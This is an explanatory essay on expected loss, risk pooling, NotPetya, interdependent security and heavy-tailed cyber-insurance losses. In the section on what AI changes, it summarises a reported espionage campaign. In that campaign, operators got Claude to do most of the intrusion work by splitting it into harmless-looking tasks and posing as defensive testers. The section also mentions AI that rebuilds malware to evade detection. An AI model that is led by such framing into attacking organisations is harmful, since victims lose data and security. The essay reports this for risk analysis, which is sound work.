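# When one successful AI-enabled attack is catastrophic: expected loss, risk pooling and investment in defence

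## Expected loss and why a single attack can upset it

Expected loss is the probability of each possible outcome times the damage it would cause, added up over all outcomes. Companies, insurers and governments use it to decide how much protection to buy against accidents, crime and cyberattacks. If a hospital has a 5% chance each year of a break-in to its computers that would cost it $2 million, its expected loss from break-ins is $100,000 a year. A safeguard that lowers the chance to 2% is worth up to $60,000 a year. Most security budgets are based on some version of this calculation, though often a rough one.

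Expected loss is a less reliable guide when one successful attack could cost more than all the others together. AI has made this problem worse. In an AI-enabled attack, AI does part of the work or supplies skill the attacker lacked, which may put very damaging attacks within reach of more people. One response is to plan for the worst case instead of averaging. Others argue that worst-case planning wastes money because it has no natural stopping point, and that a carefully computed average is still the best guide.

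*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models the expected damage per year for nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does. AI can change any of these quantities.

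### Pooling

Averages work for small, frequent losses because of pooling, or combining many risks so that good and bad results average out. Suppose each of 100 firms has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. An insurer that covers all of them expects one claim a year, but that is a poor basis for a budget because 37% of years will have no claims and 26% will have two or more. With 10,000 such firms, the insurer expects 100 claims, give or take about ten. With a million, it expects 10,000, give or take about a hundred.

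These figures differ because the total grows in proportion to the number of risks, n, while the typical deviation from it grows only with √n. As a share of the total, the deviation therefore shrinks as 1/√n, from about 100% for the hundred firms to 10% for the ten thousand and 1% for the million. The insurer can charge each firm its expected loss plus a margin and be fairly sure of staying solvent. With a hundred claims a year, it can also soon tell whether the true chance is 1% or 2%.

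All of this requires that the losses be independent of one another and that no single one be large beside the pool.

### Two risks with the same average

Two different risks can each cost $1 billion a year on average. One, the steady risk, consists of 1,000 incidents a year that cost $1 million each. The other, the rare risk, is a 1-in-100 chance each year of one incident that costs $100 billion.

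If the incidents are independent, the steady risk will cost between about $940 million and $1,060 million in 19 years out of 20. The rare risk costs nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the remaining year, so it never costs its average of $1 billion in any year.

The chance that the rare risk produces no loss for 20 years is 0.99 to the 20th power, or 82%. An analyst who estimates the expected annual loss by averaging losses over those 20 years will therefore most likely get zero. If the incident happens once, the estimate will be $5 billion, five times too high. No 20-year average can equal the true figure. Twenty years without a loss would be 98% likely if the true annual chance were 1 in 1,000, but they are not enough to rule out an annual chance of 13% by the usual 95% standard. Such a record is therefore consistent with expected annual losses of both $100 million and $13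 billion.

Spending on defence has the same problem. A measure that halves either risk saves $500 million a year on average. The saving is clear within a year for the steady risk, but for the rare risk the measure raises the chance of 20 years without a loss from 82% to 90%, and nobody could tell from the losses whether it had worked.

Past losses may have been low because attackers held back, as well as by chance. In the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, an essay from about 2024, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman argued that the main reason cyberattacks rarely disable power grids and water systems is that the states able to attack them hold back, and that the systems' security matters much less. If he is right, groups with less to fear from retaliation could make successful attacks more likely as soon as AI gave them the means, without any warning in the loss data.

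Analysts rely on judgement where there are no past cases, and their estimates vary widely. This happened even when Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change a fairly ordinary crime with plenty of history, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. The experts differed far more over quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than over probabilities. When the team combined the estimates, a minority of very high values pulled the average above the middle half of the results. The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions yet, which seems right, though the method does let experts see where they disagree.

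Waiting for better data is also risky, and for a rare, catastrophic attack, conclusive data would mostly come from the attack itself. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

### Lucky once

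On 12 October 1984 the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, England, during the Conservative Party conference, in an attempt to kill the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. Five people died, but Thatcher was unhurt. The IRA said that day that it had "only to be lucky once", whereas its opponents would "have to be lucky always". People in computer security now often repeat the remark.

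The arithmetic behind it is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1−p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1−p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1−p)^n.

With p at 0.001, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but a hundred attempts give a 9.5% chance of at least one success, and a thousand give 63%. A defender who faces ten times as many attempts and wants to stay at 9.5% must make each one ten times less likely to succeed. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists this among nine arguments that favour attackers, alongside nine that favour defenders, and does not try to settle which set is stronger.

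The formula can overstate an attacker's chance of success because it assumes that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose that nine defenders in ten have no flaw that a certain attacker can use, while the tenth has a flaw that each attempt exploits with a chance of 1%. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 1,000. Yet a thousand attempts on one defender picked at random have a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, rather than the 63% that the formula gives, because no number of attempts will work against nine defenders in ten. AI systems seem to behave somewhat like this. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision.) When an agent tried the same task several times, it succeeded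 every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the tries had been independent. These tests were not attacks, but they suggest that a thousand attempts by one model on one target are less likely to succeed than the formula implies. An attacker who does not mind which hospital or company falls, and who spreads the thousand attempts over a thousand of them, still has a 63% chance of at least one success.

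The formula also ignores the consequences of failure for the attacker. Lohn notes that a failed attempt can expose the attacker's methods and equipment, and defenders can use what they learn to block later attempts or trace the source. The Brighton bomber, for example, signed in at the hotel under a false name, but police identified him from a palm print on the registration card. They arrested him in June 1985 with four other IRA members as the group prepared bombings at seaside resorts.

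### A chain of steps

The main reply to the IRA's remark is that a serious attack is a series of steps, and the attacker has to be lucky at every one. The Brighton bombers had to get explosives into the hotel, mask their smell, hide them behind a bath and count on nobody finding them for more than three weeks. An intruder in a computer network must typically get past a firewall, install software without setting off the antivirus program, and take data out without looking unusual. A mistake at any stage can end the attempt. One exception Lohn mentions is Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read private data from web servers in more or less one move.

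If an attack needs t steps and each succeeds with probability q, the attack succeeds with probability q^t. A ten-step attack succeeds about 11% of the time when each step has an 80% chance of success, and about 60% of the time when each step has a 95% chance.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to explain why small gains in an AI model's reliability matter so much for long tasks. The chance of finishing a task drops to one half at ln(0.5)/ln(q) steps, where q is the model's reliability on each step. That is about 3 steps at 80% reliability, 14 at 95% and 69 at 99%. A rise from 95% to 99% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the task that a model can finish half the time about five times as long.

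The derivation assumes that reliability stays constant along the chain and that one error is fatal, but neither assumption quite holds. In experiments that asked models to keep a running sum, Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell as a model's own earlier mistakes accumulated in its context, although models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. Zhao found in four experiments that asking a model for twice as many steps made it less accurate even on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate through a task, then concluded in 2026 that the rate probably declines. Zhao proves that the usual evidence, a curve of success against task length, cannot establish such a decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve.

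For attacks, the assumption that one error is fatal probably matters more. Murray and colleagues multiply the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded, rather than raising a single success rate to the power of the number of steps. Where an attacker has alternative ways of doing a step, they count the step as done if any of them works. If an attacker has two independent ways of doing each step, both with an 80% chance of working, each step succeeds 96% of the time, and a ten-step attack succeeds 66% of the time instead of 11%. So a long chain of steps protects the defender mainly when a failed step raises an alarm and somebody acts on it before the attacker tries again.

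### What AI changes

A campaign of ten steps, each with an even chance of success, succeeds about once in a thousand times, which is the p of the earlier example. The table combines the two formulas to show the chance of at least one successful campaign as the steps become more reliable and the campaigns more numerous, assuming that all steps and campaigns are independent.

| Chance that each of ten steps succeeds | 1 campaign | 100 campaigns | 1,000 campaigns |
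|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 9% | 62% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Raising the chance of success at each step from 50% to 60% makes a single campaign six times as likely to succeed. Multiplying the chances also helps the defender, since one more barrier that stops half of all intruders halves every campaign's chance of success.

AI can let an attacker make more attempts, because software can run continuously and copies cost little. It can also make individual steps more reliable. And it can increase the number of capable attackers, by helping people who had the motive but lacked the skill and by letting others take on victims that were once too well defended for them. Murray and colleagues call these changes volume, efficacy and target uplift. In seven of their nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage, and no single factor accounted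 for most of the increase across the set.

A real operation illustrates the formulas. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's AI model, Claude, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators chose the targets, split the work into small tasks that looked harmless individually, and told Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from mapping networks and finding flaws to sorting the stolen data, on several targets at once. People approved the main transitions, such as the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and Anthropic estimated that they made perhaps four to six such decisions per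 campaign. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

This is an example of volume, with a few people running some thirty intrusions in parallel. Only a handful of the attempts succeeded. The model was one of the weak points in the operation, since it overstated its findings and sometimes produced passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. The group also depended on Anthropic, which could watch its accounts and closed them over about ten days. Even so, the few successful attempts got spies into large technology corporations and government agencies. The account comes from Anthropic and covers only what the attackers did with its product.

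*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IAPS, points out that the AI scaled up attacks on existing gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and did not make strong security controls obsolete. This supports the chain-of-steps reply, at least for organisations that have such controls.

The trend since then favours the attackers. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned. The share of users it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. The least skilled users employed an average of about 16 distinct techniques and the most skilled about 20, so skill no longer limits the length of the chain much. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September every class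 of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals, had adopted the 2025 group's way of working. One group had its AI rebuild and redeploy its hacking tools automatically whenever security products detected them. This weakens the argument that failed attempts set attackers back, because they now lose much less when they are detected.

### Four ways to fail, and what survives

Expected-loss reasoning can go wrong in four separate ways.

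1. Events that nobody has yet seen may set the average, above all where losses have a heavy tail, meaning that the few largest make up much or most of the total.
2. Losses may arrive together, because many systems share one flaw or one supplier.
3. The loss may be unrecoverable, so that later good years cannot make up the damage.
4. The attacker may adapt, and pick another target or method once the defender has spent the money.

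These problems call for different remedies, and a risk can have one without the others. When losses arrive together, for instance, the average does not change. Two linked risks that each average $1 million a year in losses still average $2 million together, but losses in an actual year can no longer be relied on to come anywhere near that figure.

None of the four refutes expected utility, which uses the same sum but replaces damage with how bad the outcome is for the decision-maker. A ruinous loss can then count for more than its money value. A common textbook assumption is that the harm from losing a dollar is inversely proportional to the wealth that remains. An owner with $1 trillion would then pay about $1.05 billion a year to eliminate the rare risk, hardly more than its expected loss. An owner with $120 billion would pay about $2.1 billion, and one with $101 billion about $4.6 billion.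 All three would pay close to $1 billion to eliminate the steady risk. So although the two risks have the same expected loss for every owner, they differ in expected utility, by an amount that depends on how much of the owner's wealth a single incident would take.

Expected-loss analysis can handle the other failures too, but this takes more work. Where there is no record of losses, the analyst has to estimate probabilities from engineering tests, near misses and expert judgement. The analyst also has to consider linked losses jointly and work out how the attacker would respond to each possible defence. Two careful analysts may arrive at very different numbers.

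Expected utility also breaks down when an outcome counts as infinitely bad, because the outcome's probability then no longer matters and every precaution against it looks worth buying. On the same textbook assumption, an owner with exactly $100 billion would pay any sum short of everything to escape the rare risk, even if the chance were one in a trillion. Anyone using expected utility to guide a budget therefore has to put a finite figure on catastrophe, however uncomfortable that is.

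## NotPetya, 2017: one software update, worldwide damage

On 27 June 2017, malware aimed at Ukraine spread to at least 64 countries within hours and shut down factories, ports and hospitals. It became known as NotPetya because it looked like Petya, an older ransomware program. The attack involved no AI, but it showed how much damage a single successful intrusion can cause.

The attackers broke into the Ukrainian company behind M.E. Doc, an accounting program that firms in Ukraine used to file their taxes. By mid-April they could tamper with the program's updates, which customers' computers downloaded and installed automatically. At Merck, an American drug company with an office in Ukraine, NotPetya infected about 10,000 machines in the worldwide network within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck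 & Co., Inc., et al. vs. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023).

Microsoft had already released a fix for the main flaw that NotPetya exploited. But *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) explains that one computer without the fix could expose computers that had it, because the malware could collect passwords there and use them to enter the others. NotPetya scrambled the data on each machine and demanded a ransom, but its makers had not kept track of the codes needed to unscramble it. They wanted to paralyse Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices.

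Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018. Russia denied it and, as Fortune (2018) reported, pointed out that the malware had infected Russian computers too. The victims included Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer. Even if states mostly hold back from destructive attacks, as Newman argued, their restraint protects bystanders only when they can control what they release, and whoever released NotPetya could not control its spread.

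### What it cost

The usual estimate of the worldwide damage is $10 billion. It goes back to a White House assessment that the magazine *Wired* first reported, and later accounts such as the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges Russian GRU hackers for global malware campaigns* repeat it. The losses that companies declared are much smaller. At the end of 2017 they came to about $1.2 billion, according to a count that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cited. Crosignani and colleagues later found $1.8 billion at eight large listed companies, including these five:

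| Company | Reported cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (drugs) | $670 million | Manufacturing, research and sales stopped; it could not fill some vaccine orders |
| FedEx (delivery) | $400 million | Its European business, TNT Express, still had delays six weeks later |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | It reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | The attack disrupted its global logistics |
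| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Its systems were not fully integrated, which limited the damage |

Damage in Ukraine, which the study left out, may account for much of the gap between $1.8 billion and $10 billion. The security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was there, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The study also left out Russia, private companies, hospitals and government agencies. The $10 billion figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

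NotPetya also caused harm that financial losses don't measure. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, went about a week without the computer systems it used for surgery, radiology and cardiology, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's October 2020 announcement, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware*.

The eight companies' customers also lost money. Crosignani and colleagues traced 233 of them and, where accounts were available, compared their profits before and after the attack with those of similar firms in the same country and industry. Relative to those firms, the customers' annual operating profit fell by 1.3% of their assets, about a quarter of a typical sample firm's profit. They estimated the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times the loss at the companies the malware hit directly. The standard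 error of the estimated fall in profits is nearly half the estimate, so the true total could be several billion dollars lower or higher.

Nearly all of this loss fell on customers with few alternative suppliers. Those with one to four suppliers in the affected industry lost profits worth 2.9% of their assets, while those with five or more lost nothing measurable. Spare suppliers are therefore a defence against attacks, fires and strikes alike, though they cost money in years when nothing goes wrong.

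None of the eight companies lost more than 2% of its assets, and their customers drew on cash reserves and bank credit and did not cut jobs or investment. So large firms outside Ukraine could recover, even though the losses occurred at the same time. It helped that the economy was growing and banks were willing to lend. A similar attack during a financial crisis might have been harder to recover from.

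### Thousands of risks that were one

A Danish shipping line, an American drug maker and an American biscuit manufacturer all depended on the same accounting program through their offices in Ukraine. Before the attack, they would have looked like separate risks because they worked in different industries.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which many systems fail together because they share one flaw, supplier or component. Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both will fail once in every 10,000 times they are needed. If a tenth of each generator's failures come from a fuel tank that they share, both will fail about once in every 1,000 times. The second generator then adds much less safety than its 1% failure rate suggests.

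Common causes also make pooling less effective. In the earlier example, 10,000 firms each had a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. Suppose a tenth of each firm's risk comes from a shared flaw that hits every firm at once, once in 1,000 years. The average is still 100 losses a year. In 999 years out of 1,000 there will be about 90, and the pool will look slightly safer than expected. In the other year there will be 10,000 losses, costing $10 billion. The typical deviation is more than 300 losses, compared with about ten if losses were independent. Adding firms that share the flaw doesn't help, because the deviation stays at about three times the average however large the pool grows.

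A common cause also reduces the number of intrusions an attacker needs. Having to succeed at a long chain of steps protects each victim separately only if the intruder has to start again for each one. The NotPetya attackers had to get into M.E. Doc's maker only once, and the normal update system then carried their malware to the customers. For an attack like this, AI would only have to make one difficult intrusion more likely to succeed.

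Other attacks have taken a similar route to NotPetya's. *Cyberattacks in supply chains* (Zhang, Ba and Li, 2026) examines seven major attacks, in industries from retail to energy, that exploited the trust between companies and their outside suppliers.

A common cause can damage many companies at once without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty software update, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but Fortune (2024) reported that CrowdStrike's customers included nearly 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the crash cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Its chief executive said the worldwide total could reach $15 billion, according to the technology site Neowin.

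On these estimates, CrowdStrike's accidental outage may have cost more than NotPetya, but it was much easier to repair. The faulty update stopped computers from starting, whereas NotPetya made their data unreadable. ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses* reported that CrowdStrike had more than 97% of the affected systems running again by 24 July. An attacker able to send an update to the same machines could have done far more damage.

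Companies can still have good reasons to use popular software. A large supplier can usually afford better security than a small one, and it can fix a flaw for all its customers in a day. Sharing a supplier may therefore reduce a firm's ordinary yearly losses while making a rare, very large loss possible. A firm that looks only at its own expected loss will often be right to choose the popular product, but the shared risk is visible only when all the firms' choices are considered together.

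### Why a firm may leave itself unprotected

A firm that depends on others may also have less reason to protect itself. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this with the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988 and killed 270 people. The bomb was in a suitcase that came from Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport. Pan Am could have lost the plane even if it had screened every bag that its own passengers checked in.

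The simplest version of the model has two identical airlines. An airline without screening has a chance p of suffering a loss L from a bag it accepted itself. Screening costs c and removes that risk. But if the other airline doesn't screen, there is a chance q that it passes on a bag that causes the same loss. An airline can lose the plane only once, so a second bomb adds nothing to the damage.

If the partner screens, an airline that does the same pays c, and one that doesn't expects to lose pL. Screening then pays if c is less than pL. If the partner does not screen, the comparison is between

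c + qL with screening, and pL + (1−p)qL without it.

Taking qL from both sides leaves c on one side and pL − pqL on the other. So screening pays whatever the partner does only if

c < p(1−q)L.

The extra factor, 1−q, is there because money spent on screening is wasted if a bomb arrives from the partner anyway.

Suppose that p is 0.2, q is 0.1, L is 1,000 and c is 190. These chances are far too high for real flights, but they make the sums easy. One airline's expected cost is then:

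| | Partner screens | Partner does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Airline screens | 190 | 290 |
| Airline does not screen | 200 | 280 |

If both airlines screen, each pays 190, and stopping would raise an airline's cost to 200. If neither screens, each expects to lose 280, and starting alone would raise an airline's cost to 290. Both outcomes are therefore stable (Nash equilibria), but the second costs each airline 90 more. Two well-run airlines with accurate figures could still stay in it indefinitely.

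This happens whenever screening costs between 180 and 200. Below 180, each airline screens whatever the other does. Between 200 and 280, neither will screen even if the other does, though both would be better off if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to escape because an airline that promises to screen no longer has an interest in keeping its promise.

The problem is worse for computers because malware can copy itself to every partner, while a bomb can destroy only one plane. Under Kunreuther and Heal's formula for computer networks, a firm connected to n−1 unprotected firms will still protect itself if protection costs less than p(1−q)^(n−1)L. With the same values of p, q and L, this limit falls from 180 for two firms to about 77 for ten and about 1 for fifty. If protection costs 190, ten firms that all protect themselves pay 190 each, while ten that don't can each expect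 to lose about 690. As more firms connect, they gain more by all protecting themselves, but a firm that does so alone gains less.

### Getting everyone to protect themselves

The most direct remedy is a rule that every firm must follow. In the example with two airlines, compulsory screening saves each airline 90. A small fine would also work. Any fine above 10 makes screening the cheaper choice even for an airline whose partner does not screen, so both would screen and neither would pay the fine. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress required all checked bags to be screened for bombs.

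Liability would make firms pay for the losses they pass on. An airline would then have reason to screen at any cost below (p+q)L, or 300 in the example. But proving where a loss began can be difficult, and took months of forensic work after Lockerbie. Investigators traced NotPetya's route to the accounting program M.E. Doc fairly quickly, but the program's maker could hardly have paid billions of dollars in damages. Liability gives a small supplier little reason to guard against losses far beyond what it owns.

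Customers can also apply some of the same pressure. Crosignani and colleagues found that in the six months after NotPetya, affected customers took on 13 to 15% more new suppliers in the relevant industries than comparable firms did. In 2018 they were also more likely to stop dealing with the companies the malware hit. A supplier that expects to lose business after an attack has a reason to prevent one, even if no court would hold it liable.

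A few large firms may be able to start the process by moving first. Heal, Kunreuther and Orszag (2002), in a policy brief also called *Interdependent Security*, argue that one company in a strategic position may lead all the others to follow. This works easily with two firms, because once one commits to screening, the other saves money by doing the same.

With more firms, the number that must protect themselves before the rest find it worthwhile depends heavily on the cost. Among ten identical connected firms with the same p, q and L, if protection costs 100, three protected firms are enough to make it worthwhile for the other seven. At a cost of 150 it takes seven, and at 190 it takes nine. The case for starting with a few firms is therefore strongest when protection is cheap, or when some firms, such as the maker of a widely used program, could pass on far more harm than others. Large customers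 could also refuse to deal with suppliers that lack adequate protection, much as Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines could refuse bags from airlines that do not screen.

The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that firms are identical, know the probabilities, care only about expected loss, and choose once between full protection and none. It also treats p and q as fixed, whereas an adaptive attacker picks the weakest target. Kunreuther and Heal use burglar alarms to show how much this can matter. A visible alarm sends the burglar to another house, so one owner's protection makes the neighbours less safe and gives them more reason to buy alarms. If attackers behave like that, firms may spend heavily on diverting attacks to one another.

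NotPetya also differed from the baggage example in that M.E. Doc's customers depended on a supplier rather than a partner who faced the same choice as they did. They needed the supplier's program to file taxes, and the supplier bore only a small part of the total loss. The customers could still have limited what it could pass on to them. The Israeli airline El Al screened bags that came from other airlines, and WPP lost only $15 million partly because its systems were not fully connected. In the model, a firm can spend money to reduce q as well as p, and spending on q does not depend on the partner's cooperation. Spending on q may be the better use of money against malware that arrives through a trusted update.

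### The Merck insurance case

Merck had $1.75 billion of property insurance above a deductible of $150 million. The policies covered "all risks", including the destruction of computer data, but excluded "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. Merck put its losses from NotPetya at about $1.4 billion, twice the cost it had reported for 2017. A consultant hired by the insurers concluded that people working for Russia were very likely responsible, and most of the insurers refused to pay.

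A New Jersey trial court ruled for Merck in December 2021. It reasoned that the insurers knew cyberattacks, including attacks by states, had become more common, but had left the wording of the exclusion almost unchanged for years, so Merck could expect the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare. In May 2023 the appeal court agreed and held that the exclusion required military action (Carrier Management, 2023). By then many of the insurers had settled, and the remaining eight were disputing about $700 million, just under 40% of Merck's cover.

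New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal, but the parties settled on 3 January 2024, shortly before the hearing, according to Reinsurance News (2024). The terms, including how much of the disputed money Merck received, are confidential. The court never decided whether a government's cyberattack can count as war under such a policy.

More than 30 insurers originally shared Merck's cover. Insurers often divide a large risk this way. The arrangement works well for a fire at one factory, because each insurer bears a small part of a loss that is unlikely to coincide with others. It works less well for malware that can hit many of their other customers on the same day. Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) notes that the case drew attention to cyber risk hidden in policies not written with cyberattacks in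 mind, and that insurers have since added specific exclusions for it.

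## The cyber-insurance pool: when more policies mean more risk

NotPetya caused trouble for insurers because thousands of losses came from one software update. Pooling can also fail when losses are independent, if the largest are big enough. Sharing such losses makes every member of the pool more likely to face a very large bill, and each new policy increases that likelihood. Researchers disagree about whether cyber losses are like this. The answer affects how much risk private insurers can carry and whether governments should take on the rest.

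### The Pareto distribution

Insurers often describe very large losses with the Pareto distribution, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it for incomes. If the smallest loss counts as 1, then

P(loss above x) = x^(−α).

The number α is the tail index. The lower it is, the more slowly losses become rarer as they get larger. When α is 2, one loss in 100 is above 10, and one in 10,000 is above 100. When α is 1, those frequencies rise to one in ten and one in 100.

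When α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite. If α is exactly 1, losses between 10 and 100 are ten times as large as losses between 1 and 10 but a tenth as common, so both bands add the same amount, about 2.3, to the average. Each further tenfold band adds the same amount again, and there is no last band, so the sum grows without limit. If α is less than 1, each band adds more than the one below it. The average is finite only when α is greater than 1, because each band then adds less than the one below it, and the total is α/(α−1).

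Any set of observed losses has a finite average, but when α is 1 or less, that average doesn't settle down as more losses come in. It drifts for a while, then jumps when a record loss arrives. An insurer that bases its premiums on past claims will therefore charge too little in most years and may become insolvent when a record loss arrives.

### Why sharing can make things worse

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, studied several firms facing independent Pareto losses with the same α, where α is 1 or less. They proved that if the firms share all their losses, each firm's share is more likely to exceed any given level than its own loss would have been. The shares need not be equal, and the result also holds for losses that occur only when a rare event triggers them.

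Sharing makes each bill smaller, because a firm pays only part of any loss, but it also makes bills more frequent, because the firm pays for other firms' losses too. For example, suppose two firms with α = 1 split all losses equally. Alone, each firm has a 10% chance of losing more than 10. In the pool, a single loss has to be about twice as large to cost each firm that much. A loss of that size is half as likely, but either firm could suffer it, so the two effects roughly cancel out. Sharing still makes a bill above 10 more likely, because the other firm's loss is never zero and adds to the bill.

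The proof for two losses uses the same idea. For each firm to pay at least 10, the two losses must add up to at least 20. Each loss is at least 1, so the total reaches 20 if either firm loses 19 or more. The chance that the second firm does is 1/19, or 5.3%. The chance that only the first does is 18/19 × 1/19, or 5.0%. These cases cannot both happen, so the chance that each firm pays at least 10 is at least 10.2%, which is more than the 10% that each faced alone.

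The same steps work at any level above 1 and for unequal shares. Chen and colleagues then add one firm at a time to cover larger pools. To extend the result from α = 1 to lower values, they raise the losses to a power above 1, which lowers their tail index. Averaging the raised losses always gives at least as much as raising the average loss to the same power, so the penalty for sharing remains.

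The 10.2% leaves out cases in which both losses are moderately large, such as 12 and 9. With those included, the average of two losses with α = 1 exceeds x with probability

1/x + ln(2x−1)/(2x²).

The first term is the risk a firm faces alone, and the second is the risk that pooling adds. Pooling raises the chance from 10% to 11.5% at x = 10, but only from 1% to 1.03% at x = 100.

The penalty is more serious when α is below 1, and it grows with the pool. If 100 firms share losses equally, a very large bill for each firm nearly always comes from a single loss 100 times the size of that bill. For any one firm, a loss that large is 100^α times rarer than a loss the size of the bill, but any of the 100 firms could suffer it, so pooling multiplies each firm's chance of a very large bill by about 100^(1−α).

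| Tail index α | A loss ten times as large is rarer by a factor of | Average loss, if the smallest is 1 | Chance of a very large bill in a pool of 100, compared with going alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2 | One hundredth |
| 1.24 | 17 | 5.2 | About a third |
| 1 | 10 | Infinite | About the same |
| 0.65 | 4.5 | Infinite | About five times |

For an insurer, the bill in this table is the average claim per policy. If the insurer holds a fixed amount of capital per policy and α is below 1, selling more policies makes claims more likely to exceed its capital. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2026) points out that even ordinary pooling raises the chance of a small bill, since members who would have paid nothing now pay a little. With extremely heavy tails, pooling raises the chance that the bill will exceed any given amount, large or small.

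The theorem can't apply to losses with a finite average. Sharing doesn't change a firm's average bill, but if it made the bill more likely to exceed every level, the average would have to rise. With a finite average, sharing must therefore make some bills less likely, and these are the large ones that people buy insurance against.

Expected utility cannot rank going alone against joining the pool if a firm counts these losses in full, because both come out infinitely bad. But a firm with limited liability can lose no more than it owns, and the rest falls on its creditors and customers. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) shows that such a firm is better off keeping its own risk. In the paper's market model, firms with these losses never share them with one another, but both sides may gain if the firms pass losses to outsiders who have no such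 losses of their own and can tolerate more risk.

### Are cyber losses like this?

The lowest estimates of the tail index α come from losses that became public. Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, took 1,579 cyber incidents from a database of operational losses (those from failed systems, human error, fraud and similar causes). Eling and Schnell (2020), in *Capital Requirements for Cyber Risk and Cyber Risk Insurance*, used historical losses to test the rules on how much capital insurers must hold. Chen and colleagues cite both papers for an α between 0.6 and 0.7, about the same as for nuclear accidents. One weakness is that large losses are more likely than small ones to become public and enter such a database.

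*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) found even heavier tails. It used records from Advisen, an American company that collects reports of cyber incidents from news media, regulators and other public sources. Its estimates of α were below 0.5 for most types of incident and most industries. But only 3,792 of the more than 132,000 incidents between 2008 and 2020 had both a recorded loss and the details about the affected company that the analysis needed.

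Many of those 3,792 cases weren't attacks. In the largest group, with 1,417 cases, companies contacted people or disclosed their information without permission. Only six cases involved industrial controls, the category that includes attacks on power plants and electrical grids. Single cases can also dominate the totals. The median of 668 losses in the information industry was about $38,000, but one loss of $5 billion made up more than 60% of the total. That loss was probably the penalty Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019 for violating users' privacy.

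The same records also fit a less alarming curve. Cyentia's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020) reports that Advisen's losses "neatly fit a lognormal distribution", in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. Large losses can still be far above the typical one, but the average is finite. Malavasi and colleagues' own tests could not rule out a lognormal distribution for 11 of their 14 types of incident. The two curves look alike where data are plentiful and differ mainly in what they predict for losses larger than any on record.

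In *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2023), Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues used several methods to estimate α from the Advisen losses. They did this with and without the largest losses, because some huge reported figures may never have turned into actual losses. The estimates varied widely. Depending on the method, the resulting premiums ranged from affordable to so high that the risk would be uninsurable.

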